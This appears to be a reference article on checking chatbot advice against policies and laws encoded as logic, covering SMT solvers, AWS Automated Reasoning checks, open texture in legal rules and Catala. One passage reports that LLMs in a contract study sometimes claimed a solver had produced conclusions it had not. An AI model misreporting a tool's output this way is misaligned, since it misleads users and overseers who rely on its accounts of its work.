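# Checking free-text AI advice against encoded rules: what formal verification can and cannot establish

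## How advice is checked against encoded rules

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that something meets a precise specification. Engineers developed it for computer hardware and software, where a proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. Researchers now apply the same tools to prose written by large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that her ticket qualifies for a refund. To check whether that answer follows from the airline's written refund policy, a person could read both and judge. Another language model could do the same, but it might make the same mistakes as the chatbot. Formal verification instead involves rewriting the policy and the answer as formulas and having a program work out whether the answer follows.

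*Encoded rules* are laws or policies rewritten as logical formulas or code that a computer can apply. The rewriting is called *formalization*, or *autoformalization* when a language model does it. A formalization is *faithful* if it matches the meaning of the original text under a stated *reading*, which is one defensible interpretation of a text that allows several.

In three 2023 papers, *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues), *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues) and *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues), a language model wrote the formulas and a separate program did the deduction, mostly on logic puzzles and textbook-style problems. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has since built a product for company policies, called Automated Reasoning checks. AWS announced its general release on August 6, 2025 (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock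 Guardrails*, 2025). *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the product's design and reports that, at the strictest setting, fewer than 1% of test cases were wrong answers that the check passed as valid.

### Predicates, vocabulary and entailment

A *predicate* is a named property or relation that is true or false of a case, such as "the passenger was denied boarding". Predicates and quantities together make up the *vocabulary*, the fixed list in which both the rules and the advice must be expressed. The product's documentation, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, has a small example about parental leave. Its vocabulary contains two predicates, whether the employee works full-time and whether the employee is eligible for leave, and one quantity, the number of months worked. A single rule connects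 them: if an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, the employee is eligible. In the notation that the system uses, which puts each operator before the things it operates on, the rule looks like this:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

Nothing in a formula ties the symbol `isFullTime` to full-time work. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, point out that renaming every symbol leaves a formula logically identical, so nobody can judge whether it is faithful without an ordinary-language description of each symbol. They give three formalizations of "Every student passed some exam". One treats exams as objects, which lets other rules refer to a particular exam. Another has a single predicate for having passed some exam, so it cannot record which exam it was. A more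 detailed version adds grades. All three can be correct, but they allow different conclusions. Before any advice arrives, whoever picks the vocabulary has already decided which of these conclusions are possible.

Rules and premises *entail* a claim if the claim must be true whenever they are true. This is stricter than the everyday sense of "follows from". *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a non-disclosure agreement that lets the recipient use confidential information solely for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This clause does not entail that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may never state the purpose of the disclosure. Many readers would still draw that conclusion. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 inferences from real agreements under the strict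 definition and moved 71 of them from "entailed" to "neutral", which they attributed to missing assumptions. Their two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and most disagreements were about whether the text gave a conclusion enough support.

An *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver* is a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical formulas can all be true together. If they can, the solver produces an example that gives every item in the vocabulary a value and makes all the formulas true. If they cannot, it returns "unsatisfiable". To test whether the rules and premises entail a claim, one gives the solver the rules, the premises and the denial of the claim. If these cannot all be true together, the claim must be true whenever the rules and premises are, which is what entailment means. For a full-time employee of 18 months, the solver receives the leave rule, the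 two facts, and the statement that the employee is *not* eligible. That statement contradicts the rule and the facts, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which shows that they entail the employee's eligibility.

### The four steps

The rules are encoded before anyone asks for advice. In the system that Bayless and colleagues describe, a program splits the policy document into passages, and an LLM writes vocabulary and rules for each one. The program then merges items that appear to mean the same thing. People who know the policy can inspect and correct the result. They don't have to repeat this work for each answer, because every later check reuses the same rules. Some terms are hard to encode because they have open texture, which means that their meaning does not settle in advance how they apply to unforeseen cases.

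An LLM then translates the exchange into *premises*, the facts the advice relies on, and a *claim*, the conclusion supposed to follow from them. The premises often come from the user's question. If a user writes that she works full-time, has been with the company for 18 months and wants to know about parental leave, her employment status and length of service are premises, and the chatbot's "yes, you are eligible" is the claim. A long answer may contain several claims that rest on different premises, and the system tests each separately. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) uses a broadly similar design with a different kind of logic and solver. In that design, the LLM that extracts the facts receives a list of the available vocabulary but never the full policy.

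In the third step, the solver computes the logical relationship between the encoded rules, the premises and the claim, without using a language model.

The last step is a report, whose main part is the *verdict*, the solver's result for the claim. Amazon's system also includes evidence. For some verdicts it lists the rules responsible, and for others it gives scenarios, which are sets of values that would make the claim true or false. According to Bayless and colleagues, this is enough for an outsider with a theorem prover to derive the result again from the encoded rules. Some reports contain no verdict because the text was too long, the vocabulary had no words for it, or translations by several LLMs did not match.

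### What the verdicts mean

M stands for the encoded rules, P for the premises and C for the claim. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⊨ means "entails". The definitions below come from Bayless and colleagues. The two right-hand columns restate them as queries for an SMT solver.

| Verdict | Definition | Can M, P and C all be true? | Can M, P and ¬C all be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | Yes | No |
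| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | No | Yes |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P entails neither C nor ¬C | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | No | No |

A claim is valid if it must be true given the rules and premises, and invalid if it must be false. It is "satisfiable" if it could be either, depending on something the premises leave open. For example, if an employee mentions 18 months of service but not whether she works full-time, the claim that she is eligible is satisfiable. The name is slightly misleading, because logicians would ordinarily also call a valid claim with consistent premises satisfiable.

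"Impossible" means that the premises contradict the rules, so no case fits both. For example, the user may have described herself as both full-time and part-time. The rules can also contradict each other. If one grants vacation days to all employees and another grants them to none, no employee can satisfy both. A system has to test for impossibility before it tests for the other results, because contradictory statements entail every claim. The formal conditions for "valid" and "invalid" then both hold, and a system that tested only for validity would approve any claim.

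The definitions also show where a formula can differ from the rule as people understand it. Bayless and colleagues include sample verdicts in a prompt for an LLM judge. In one example, the policy grants parental leave to employees with at least a year of service, and the verdict is "invalid" for advice that someone with three months qualifies. Most people would agree, but if the rule is encoded only as "if a year of service, then leave", it doesn't cover employees with less, and the solver would return "satisfiable". To get "invalid", whoever encodes the rule must add that *only* employees with at least a year of service qualify, which the policy leaves to common sense.

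### A worked example: the park ticket

Bayless and colleagues illustrate their system with a policy for park admission. Regular admission costs $50, and low-season admission costs 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a flat $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits in blocks of five at $0.60 each, and each credit pays for $1 of admission. Credits may cover up to half of the final admission, and visitors who use them cannot get a discount of more than 25%. A 10% federal tax then applies to "the final expense".

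A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season. The chatbot answers that she does not have enough money. The translated premises are that the visitor is a senior, that it is low season and that she has $35.40. The translated claim is that she cannot enter.

Without credits, the low-season price of $37.50 falls to $22.50 with the senior discount, rises to $32.50 with the processing fee, and comes to $35.75 with tax. That leaves her 35 cents short, so the chatbot's "no" appears correct. Bayless and colleagues asked two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, to judge the answer. Both did this calculation and called the "no" valid. They dismissed credits because using them lowers the discount, but neither calculated what the visit would cost with them.

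The solver found a cheaper way for her to get in, using credits. Her discount falls to 25%, so the price is $28.125, or $38.125 with the processing fee. She buys 15 credits for $9, which cover $15 of this, and pays the remaining $23.125 in cash. That comes to $32.125, and a 10% tax on that amount brings the total to $35.34, six cents less than she has.

The system returns the verdict "satisfiable" and two scenarios, one in which she has 15 credits and enters and one in which she has no credits and does not. Because the premises do not specify whether she buys credits, the verdict would be "invalid" only if she could enter regardless of how many she bought. A person who asks "Can I visit?" presumably wants to know whether there is any way to do it. On that reading, the chatbot's "no" is plainly wrong, and "satisfiable" understates the error.

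This calculation depends on what "the final expense" means. Bayless and colleagues charge the tax on the money the visitor spends. The tax could equally apply to the whole admission fee of $38.125, however she pays it, much as a shop might tax the full price of goods bought partly with vouchers. The tax would then be $3.81, bringing the total from $32.125 to $35.94. This second total is this reference's own calculation, not the paper's.

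| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Admission fee before tax | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Money spent before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total, with tax on the money spent | $35.75 | $35.34 |
| Total, with tax on the whole fee | $35.75 | $35.94 |

Taxing the whole fee makes credits the worse deal, and buying only five or ten of them costs even more ($39.94 and $37.94). Every option now costs more than $35.40. The rules and premises therefore entail that she cannot enter, which makes the chatbot's "no" valid. The two Claude models gave the right label, but without doing the calculation that would justify it.

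Even this result depends on three assumptions that the policy does not spell out. The limit on credits must be half the fee before tax, as in the rule that Bayless and colleagues print. With a limit of half the taxed fee, she could use 20 credits and pay $33.94. She must also be unable to decline the senior discount, since without the discount and its processing fee she could get in for $35.25. Finally, she must use every credit she buys, because otherwise she could buy 20, use 19 and pay $34.94. If any one of these assumptions is dropped, the verdict goes back to "satisfiable".

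### Where meaning can be lost

The solver determines exactly what follows from the formulas it receives, so the two readings of the tax sentence give different results, each correct for its own formulas. AWS's documentation warns that translation by LLMs may contain errors, but describes the solver's step as mathematically sound. The system can still fail to return an answer when an input is too complex, so AWS advises customers to avoid complicated arithmetic such as exponents. The guarantee also holds only if the solver runs. Wang and colleagues asked five LLMs to reach their classifications by running a solver on formulas the models had written. All five sometimes presented a conclusion as the solver's when the real solver gave a different one, at rates from 15.3% for the OpenAI model to 52.5% for Qwen.

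The other three steps depend on interpretation. In the park example, the encoding fixed one meaning of "expense", and a reader of the verdict would not learn that there had been a choice. A trace of this problem appears in the printed output, where the final admission fee is the pre-tax amount ($38.125) if the visitor enters and the after-tax amount ($35.75) if she does not. Encodings can also be incomplete. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* acknowledges known gaps in some of the policies that its LLM encoded.

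For contracts, Wang and colleagues call the translation into logic the "primary bottleneck". They ran each model's formulas through a solver and compared the results with their own labels. Results from Claude Sonnet 4.6's formulas matched the labels 74.5% of the time, and those from the other four models' formulas matched between 42% and 60% of the time. Some of the labels are debatable, but most of the mismatches must come from the formulas, because the solver adds no errors of its own. In 2026, AWS introduced an automatic procedure that rewrites the descriptions of vocabulary items so that fewer translations are ambiguous (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*).

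Reporting loses meaning mostly by merging distinct results. When an answer contains several claims, AWS uses the worst finding as the overall result, and Bayless and colleagues count every result other than "valid" as "not valid" when they score their system. For the park visitor, "not valid" would hide the most useful part of the output, that 15 credits might get her in. The report also gives a confidence score for the translation, which here was the maximum, 1.0. That score measures how closely several LLMs' interpretations of the question and answer match, not whether the encoded tax rule is the right reading of the policy.

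## Sorting rules by whether they can be encoded

An encoder can turn almost any provision into a formula. A rule that bans vehicles from a park might become:

`(=> (and isVehicle inPark) isProhibited)`

The solver can apply this formula, but it cannot determine whether a child's electric scooter is a vehicle, so that value has to come from outside the solver. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent that the park bans her son's scooter, and the LLM that translates the advice records the scooter as a vehicle. The solver returns "valid", but that result depends on the LLM's classification of the scooter, which is the only question in dispute.

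People have to sort the provisions before encoding them. Some become formulas that decide cases from facts people are unlikely to dispute, such as a date of birth or the width of a corridor. Others become formulas that need someone to supply a judgment in each case. Many long provisions contain both kinds of rule.

### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He was arguing against the view that a statement about physical objects means the same as some list of observations that would verify it, because he thought no such list could be complete. Suppose an animal looks and behaves like a cat but grows to an enormous size, or comes back to life after dying. The ordinary meaning of "cat" does not settle whether it is one, because nobody has needed to decide. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) describes the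 idea as possible vagueness, meaning that a word works well today but a case could turn up that makes its use doubtful.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law, using the example of a rule against vehicles in the park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart argued that legislators cannot prevent such doubts because they cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. People who banned vehicles to keep a park quiet were thinking of cars and buses, and may never have weighed that quiet against children's enjoyment of electric toys. When a child brings a toy car to the park, someone has to make that choice for the first time, and the dictionary definition of "vehicle" does not settle it.

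Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, points out similarities between Hart's account and prototype theory in linguistics, which holds that people classify things by how closely they resemble a typical example. If people apply "vehicle" that way, any list of conditions an encoder writes for `isVehicle` will fit typical vehicles and become less reliable as cases resemble them less.

Even terms that look settled can be disputed. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024) gives the example of a pregnant woman in Texas who drove alone in a lane open only to cars with at least two people in them. After the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, she contested her ticket, arguing that her unborn child was the second person. An encoder would have written "occupants at least 2" without specifying whether an unborn child counts. In Switzerland, the highest court had to decide whether a driver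 who unbuckles her seat belt at a red light does so "while driving", and held that she does.

In Waismann's sense, almost every word for a physical thing has open texture, so an encoder who rejected all such words would encode almost nothing. More useful questions are how often doubtful cases are likely to come up and who should decide them.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and discretion

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. A vague word is already uncertain in everyday cases, as when people disagree about where "pink" ends or how many grains make a heap. A stipulation can fix this. If a park bans fires "near" the pond, the authority can replace "near" with "within 10 metres". It can also define "vehicle", but any definition could still leave doubt about whether a machine that nobody has imagined yet counts as one.

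An ambiguous text, by contrast, has two or more distinct meanings and may be clear once the reader knows which one applies. "To sanction" can mean to approve or to punish. Ambiguity can also come from grammar. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) describes how the legal scholar Layman Allen analyzed the word "unless" in an American patent statute. The same problem arises with a sign reading "no dogs unless on a lead". The sign bans dogs without a lead, but it may either permit every dog on a lead or leave that to other rules. If a chatbot tells a visitor that she may bring her dog on a lead, the advice is "valid" on the first reading and only "satisfiable" on the second.

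A rule grants discretion when it leaves a decision to a particular person. Even if every word in "the park manager may admit vehicles for special events" is clear, the formula still lacks the manager's decision. An encoder can represent that decision as a fact to look up, `managerGavePermission`, but should not try to predict it.

Words like "reasonable" are harder to classify. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" as terms designed to resist formalization, and applies Hart's phrase "open texture" to them. They do leave cases open, but drafters use them to delegate decisions, whereas the gap in "vehicle" was an oversight. This difference affects what an encoder is entitled to do. Defining "vehicle" for the cases at hand finishes the drafter's work, at some risk of getting it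 wrong, but replacing "within a reasonable time" with "within 14 days" takes a decision away from the judge or official who was supposed to make it.

### Obstacles in a real statute

In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants spent two weeks translating parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 into Turnip, a programming language for legal rules. In the first week they worked separately, and their lists of predicates barely overlapped. Much of what they encoded concerned "fair dealing", the exceptions that let people use copyright works without permission for purposes such as research or news reporting.

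Vague wording was a common obstacle. The exception for news sometimes requires a "sufficient acknowledgment of the work". The Act defines this elsewhere as an acknowledgment that identifies the work by its title or another description, and usually the author as well. Someone may still have to judge whether a particular description identifies the work. The coders turned phrases like this into predicates and put an asterisk in each predicate's description to warn later users that a person must interpret the term.

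Other difficulties came from how sentences refer to one another. Section 31 lists the exclusive rights in a literary, dramatic or musical work, including the right to make an adaptation of it. A later item extends some of those rights to adaptations of "the first-mentioned work", and the reader has to go back through the section to find which work that is. This is tedious, but there is one intended answer, and once somebody has found it, the encoded rule can refer to that work directly.

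Section 36 deals with people who authorize someone else's infringement. A court must consider matters that "include the following": the person's power to prevent the act, the relationship between the two people, and any reasonable steps to avoid it. The word "include" means that a court may also consider other matters, so a formula with only these three conditions would misstate the rule. Adding a fourth predicate for "any other relevant matter" avoids this mistake, but someone must still decide what else is relevant in each case.

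Case law made even simple-looking wording hard to encode. The exception in section 40 covers "research or study", which one assistant encoded as a single predicate and another as two. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, which favours two predicates, but the assistants were working from the statute alone. Even an encoder who reads all the cases may have to revise the formula after a later judgment.

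Finally, some facts do not exist or are not known when the encoder is at work. One of the matters in section 36 is "the extent (if any) of the person's power to prevent" the infringement, which depends on evidence about a particular person. The encoder cannot ask a court in advance, since Australian courts rule only on actual disputes. Missing facts do not in themselves prevent encoding. The parental-leave rule can be encoded without knowing an employee's months of service, because the employer can look those up in a payroll record later, whereas establishing a person's "power to prevent" something may take a trial.

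### How much of a rulebook can be encoded

*The challenge of open-texture in law* attempts to measure the problem using 26 participants and four European legal texts: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a directive on data protection in law enforcement, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. It defines open texture much more broadly than Waismann did, to include vagueness, ambiguity, missing detail and contested concepts such as "liberty".

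In the main experiment, 20 law students worked in pairs, and each student read about 5,000 words. They flagged a word if it met at least one of four criteria: more than one quantity fits it (as with "periodically"), it has a wide range of meanings, it has no agreed definition, or it expresses a value. They also rated how open each flagged word was from 1 to 5. In a second round, each student saw the words that only their partner had flagged and could add them to their own list.

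The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The average was 0.24 after the first round and 0.70 after the second. *The challenge of open-texture in law* treats the second figure as evidence that legal scholars can agree on which words are open-textured. The students gave much the same mix of reasons in both rounds, which suggests that they weren't just answering mechanically. But by the second round they had seen their partners' answers, and it is easier to accept a colleague's suggestion than to arrive at it alone. The first-round figure is therefore more relevant to someone who plans to give the sorting to one lawyer.

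Agreement on the ratings was weaker than the paper suggests. When both partners had flagged a word, their ratings differed by an average of 1.1 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second. Two people choosing at random, with each of the five values equally likely, would differ by 1.6 on average.

The researchers then counted every clause that contained at least one word on the final list. These made up 66% of clauses across the four texts, compared with 60% using a separate list from an earlier, smaller exercise. The share depends heavily on how much agreement is required to list a word. For the GDPR, 48% of clauses counted as open-textured when both partners had to flag a word independently, 65% after the second round, and 75% when one student was enough.

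In *Automated compliance checking in healthcare building design*, Soliman-Junior, Tzortzopoulos and colleagues (2021) split five UK documents on the design of healthcare buildings into 3,816 separate requirements and asked which could become logical rules. A requirement passed if they could rewrite it, without interpreting its content, as a sentence with a subject, a verb and an object that was either true or false. By this test, 47% could become rules. Of these, 94% were logically simple, needing only one or a few pieces of data that are explicit in a building model.

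The researchers then tried one of the documents, on primary care buildings, in Solibri Model Checker, a commercial program that checks digital building models. Of the document's 782 requirements, 419 could become logical rules, but only 221 fitted the types of rule the software offered.

| Body of rules | What the count includes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Clauses with no word on the students' final list | 35% |
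| Law enforcement directive | Same | 32% |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | Same | 26% |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Same | 46% |
| Five UK documents on healthcare buildings | Requirements that can become logical rules | 47% |
| The document on primary care buildings | Same | 54% |
| The document on primary care buildings | Requirements that Solibri could check | 28% |

These percentages measure different things. In the European texts, a clause counts as open if it contains a single open word, which makes the texts look harder to encode than they are. Under the GDPR, for example, a company must report a data breach to the regulator "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after learning of it. "Undue" and "feasible" call for judgment, but a computer can easily check the 72 hours. This may explain why *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language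 for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* puts data protection among the areas of law that suit formalization, and constitutional interpretation among those that don't. But the table doesn't support a division by subject. The human rights convention has a larger share of clauses without open words than the GDPR, perhaps because more than half of its articles deal with how its court works.

The students also judged the words in each text without looking up definitions in other laws or court decisions. Some words they flagged may have a settled legal meaning, which would make the count too high. But a definition can itself contain open words, which the count does not include.

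The healthcare figures have their own biases. Splitting sentences into small requirements separates the measurable parts from the rest, and one document full of room dimensions supplies almost half of the total. Three researchers classified the requirements after the same training, working at neighbouring desks, and one of them reviewed every result. This helps consistency but doesn't show whether another team would have reached 47%. One of their examples of a translatable requirement is that designers should consider lighting with movement detectors in toilets. A program can check whether the building model contains such lights, but not whether an architect considered them and decided against them, which the guidance appears to allow.

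The 28% is the most dated of these figures, because it partly reflects the limits of one product. LLMs can now write a checking program for each rule. Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ARCHER* on ten building-code requirements, for a system designed with Singapore's regulations in mind. Experts first wrote out each rule as an unambiguous sequence of steps, and a team of AI agents turned the steps into code. With one inexpensive model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, the programs' labels matched the expert's for 95% of the building elements that either had labelled. Better programming of this kind should bring the share of requirements that run as code closer to the share that can become logical rules, but it does little for the requirements that need interpretation. The experts had already done the interpreting in this test, and Anand and colleagues note that even a simple rule about the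 dimensions of a parking space can have several plausible interpretations. Their system also keeps a "manual check" result for cases that geometry cannot settle, such as a staircase with an ambiguous shape.

LLMs might also help with the sorting. Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, propose using them to find open-textured terms automatically. The LLMs' output is hard to score, because law students working alone agree so little that there is no obvious answer key.

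### Open wording or more precise drafting

One remedy for open wording is to write rules more precisely in the first place, as Allen had argued since the 1950s. Ma and Wilson recount how Allen broke down a section of the Uniform Sales Act about when a seller may cancel a sale. Each condition could be read as working in one direction only, like the narrow reading of the dog sign, or in both. A provision with N such conditions has 2ᴺ possible readings, eight in this case. Courts tended to adopt one of them because other sections of the statute supported it. A drafter who had that reading in mind could have written it down without losing anything.

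Soliman-Junior and colleagues make a similar case for some vague terms. They distinguish "natural" subjectivity, which comes from an abstract aim, from "artificial" subjectivity, which comes from poor writing. One document requires "adequate sound insulation" between rooms, while a technical memorandum from a separate series of health guidance sets acceptable noise levels in decibels. Replacing "adequate" with a reference to those levels would make the requirement checkable. The same fix would not work for a "safe and secure" children's play area, because no single measurement captures safety.

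The case for leaving rules open is partly practical. Legislators can't list every situation, and a broad word often lets them agree on a law when they would not agree on the details. The case also rests on principle. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver argues that people misunderstand legal rules when they think of them as commands that would enforce themselves given good enough technology. A legal rule takes effect when people interpret it in context, and the people it affects can argue about what it should mean for them. Code fixes an interpretation in advance. Diver gives the example of a benefits calculator whose results people treat as legally accurate even when they are not. A claimant who trusts the calculator may never learn that the result could be disputed.

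These arguments are mostly about different defects. Diver's objection has a lot of force against replacing "reasonable" with a fixed number, but little against clarifying a cross-reference like "the first-mentioned work", because nobody's rights depend on that reference being hard to follow. Ma and Wilson observe that uncertainty in grammar is often accidental and uncertainty in meaning often deliberate, but they warn against treating this as a rule. An unclear "unless" may be a slip, or it may be a compromise between two sides. An encoder who clarifies it without asking could be settling a dispute that the drafters chose to leave open.

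Whether a vague rule can be encoded depends heavily on who can change its wording. An airline that finds "prompt notice" in its refund policy can change it to "within seven days" and tell its customers, but a company encoding a statute has to take the wording as it is.

A checker can still test parts of a provision when one of its terms is left open. *Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that a program could check the structure of a legal argument without judging its outcome, for instance whether a court that balances several rights has discussed all of them. Section 40 of the Copyright Act would suit this approach because it lists five matters to consider in deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. A program could report that advice addressed only four of them, even though it could not determine whether the use was fair.

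### A procedure for sorting a provision

The guidance on healthcare buildings requires children's play areas to be safe and secure and to lie off a main waiting area. Their size should be based on 10% of the number of waiting places, with 2 square metres per child and space for at least three children. An encoder could sort these requirements, or any others, as follows.

1. Split the provision into parts that a person could comply with or break separately. Here the parts are the location of the play area, its size, and its safety and security.
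2. Replace each cross-reference with the thing it refers to. Note whether each list is complete and whether each "if" or "unless" works in one direction or both. Where the text allows two readings, record both and leave the choice to someone with the authority to make it.
3. For each remaining term, ask what a person would have to look at to give it a value. The number of waiting places is on the floor plan, so the size requirement can become a formula that settles cases. If the answer is unclear, have two people apply the term separately to the same ten cases. Frequent disagreement means that the term needs judgment.
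4. Look for a definition of any term that needs judgment, in the same document, in related rules and in court decisions. "Adequate sound insulation" would leave the list of open terms at this step.
5. If there is no definition, find out why. When the wording is merely careless, ask the owner of the rules to correct it. When it leaves a decision to someone, keep the term as a predicate and record who supplies its value. "Safe and secure" belongs here, with a qualified inspector as the likely person.
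6. Try a few awkward cases on the parts that seem settled. A play area that doubles as a corridor, for example, would show whether the formula for its size counts floor space that children cannot use.
7. Label each part as one that settles cases from reported facts, one that settles them only after a named person has made a judgment, or one that the check leaves out. Keep the label with the encoded rule so that it can appear next to any verdict that relies on it.

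## Writing rules so that exceptions, duties and dates survive

After deciding which provisions to encode, an encoder has to choose a formal language. Ordinary if-then logic works well for the parental-leave rule, but less well for a general rule whose exceptions appear pages later, a duty that somebody fails to perform, or a deadline "two years after" some date. Other languages handle these cases better, but each has its own drawbacks.

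### The British Nationality Act as a program

Researchers met most of these problems in the 1980s. In July and August 1983, a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without a lawyer's help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the full translation, which has about 500 rules. The group ran roughly 150 of them, which cover how people acquire citizenship, on a small computer.

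"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" uses the logic behind the programming language Prolog, in which each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. Under section 1(1), for example, someone born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of birth, a parent is a citizen or is settled in the country. To check whether Peter is a citizen, the program starts from that conclusion and works back through the conditions. When it reaches one that no rule can settle, such as Peter's place of birth, it asks the user. The paper's approach to vague conditions is to assume that they hold and give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character."

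Section 11 makes certain people citizens on the day the Act took effect, apart from those whom a separate subsection excludes. The group gave the exclusion its own predicate and mentioned it in the general rule, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
x becomes a citizen under section 11(1)
  if x was a citizen of the UK and Colonies just before that day
  and x had the right of abode in the UK
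  and not [section 11(2) prevents x from becoming a citizen]
```

The "not" here is *negation as failure*, which means that "not Q" holds when every attempt to prove Q fails. The exclusion therefore affects a person only if the program can prove that it covers her.

This depends on a *closed-world assumption*, which treats anything the program cannot prove as false. SMT solvers do not use this assumption, so the rule "if a year of service, then leave" did not settle the case of an employee with three months of service. A logic program would derive that she gets no leave. That is usually what the drafters meant, but it is wrong if she qualifies under another document that nobody encoded. Sergot and colleagues similarly warn that the assumption would fail for citizenship if people could also acquire it in a way the Act does not cover.

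The Act's rule on abandoned babies needs two meanings of "not". A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown", so the program should grant citizenship if it fails to show that the parents do not qualify. "Fails to show" is negation as failure, but "do not qualify" has to be an ordinary denial. If both are negation as failure, the program cannot show that an unknown parent qualifies, so it concludes that the parent does not and refuses citizenship, contrary to the Act. The group avoided this by having the program ask the user about the parents' status only when somebody has identified both of them.

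If the parents turn up later and do not qualify, the program has to withdraw its conclusion. Logicians call reasoning *nonmonotonic* when a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. With entailment, by contrast, a claim that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more.

The group also had to rewrite its rules repeatedly as it read further. The Act lets illegitimate children become legitimate when their parents marry, so the group had to change "is a parent of" to "is a parent of on a given date" in every rule that used it. Some provisions depend on what would have happened if a person had not died. For these, the group wrote one set of rules for living people and another for dead people, which it found extremely tedious.

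### A correct answer that the solver calls impossible

Sergot and colleagues suggested that an airline might use the same techniques for its rules on refunding tickets. When Bayless and colleagues encoded an airline's refund policy almost four decades later, the exceptions caused trouble. The policy begins with a broad statement that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they did not travel. Later it lists special circumstances in which such passengers may qualify after all. Their system turned these passages into separate rules, including these two:

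```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)) (not isRefundEligible))
(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING) isRefundEligible)
```

A passenger writes that her flight operated but she did not travel because the airline denied her boarding. The chatbot correctly answers that she is eligible for a refund. Her premises meet the conditions of both rules, so the rules entail both that she is eligible and that she is not. Together, the two formulas therefore imply that no passenger in her situation exists, and the solver returns "impossible". It would return the same verdict for the wrong answer, that she gets nothing.

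In this test, the verdict on her question revealed the conflict because the report listed the two rules responsible. Asking the solver whether all the rules can be true together would not reveal it, because they can be as long as nobody is in her position. Bayless and colleagues found that "impossible" verdicts consistently pointed to inconsistencies of this kind, and human review of the policy made the check more accurate.

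The simplest repair adds the exception to the conditions of the general rule:

```
(=> (and didFlightOperate
         (not didPassengerTravel)
         (not (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)))
    (not isRefundEligible))
```

The chatbot's answer is now "valid", but the general rule no longer matches any one sentence of the policy, and every further exception means editing it again. Legalese's *Default Reasoning and Exceptions*, part of the documentation for a legal programming language, gives the example of a suspended driving licence. A suspension stops someone from driving unless a court has stayed it. An encoder can write a single condition requiring that the licence is not suspended or that a court has stayed the suspension. This gives the right results, but no line of code corresponds to the provision on suspension. If the legislature adds a second ground for a stay, the encoder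 has no obvious place to put it.

### The repair in Catala

Catala is a programming language for legislation in which an exception can be written separately from the rule it modifies. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced it in *Catala* (2021) and tried it on US tax law and French family benefits, where they found a bug in the official software. Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people leave some of the profit from selling their home out of their taxable income. One paragraph caps this amount at $250,000, and later paragraphs raise the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples and some recently widowed sellers.

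In Catala, the two refund rules could look like this:

```
label no_travel
definition refund_eligible under condition
  flight_operated and not passenger_travelled
consequence equals false

exception no_travel
definition refund_eligible under condition
  denied_boarding
consequence equals true
```

Merigoux and colleagues write a definition with its exceptions as ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- v⟩, where c is the condition of the general rule, v is its value, and each e is an exception, which may have exceptions of its own. If exactly one exception produces a value, that value is the result. If two or more do, the program stops with a conflict error. If none does, the result is v when c is true and empty when c is false.

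For the passenger whom the airline kept off the flight, c is true but the exception produces "true", so she is eligible. Without the word `exception`, the program would stop and report a conflict between the two definitions. It would also stop with an error for a passenger whose flight never operated and who was not denied boarding, because neither definition covers her. From that error, the encoder knows to look for the passage that covers her.

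The encoder still has to decide which exception takes priority when two apply, a legal decision that the program cannot make. Catala's tutorial *Conditional definitions and exceptions* uses a made-up tax code with a standard rate of 20%, a rate of 15% for people with at least two children, and no tax for people on very low incomes. The program stops when given a parent of three with a very low income, because neither exception outranks the other. The tutorial resolves this by making the exemption an exception to the family rate, since the exemption comes later in the tax code and favours the taxpayer.

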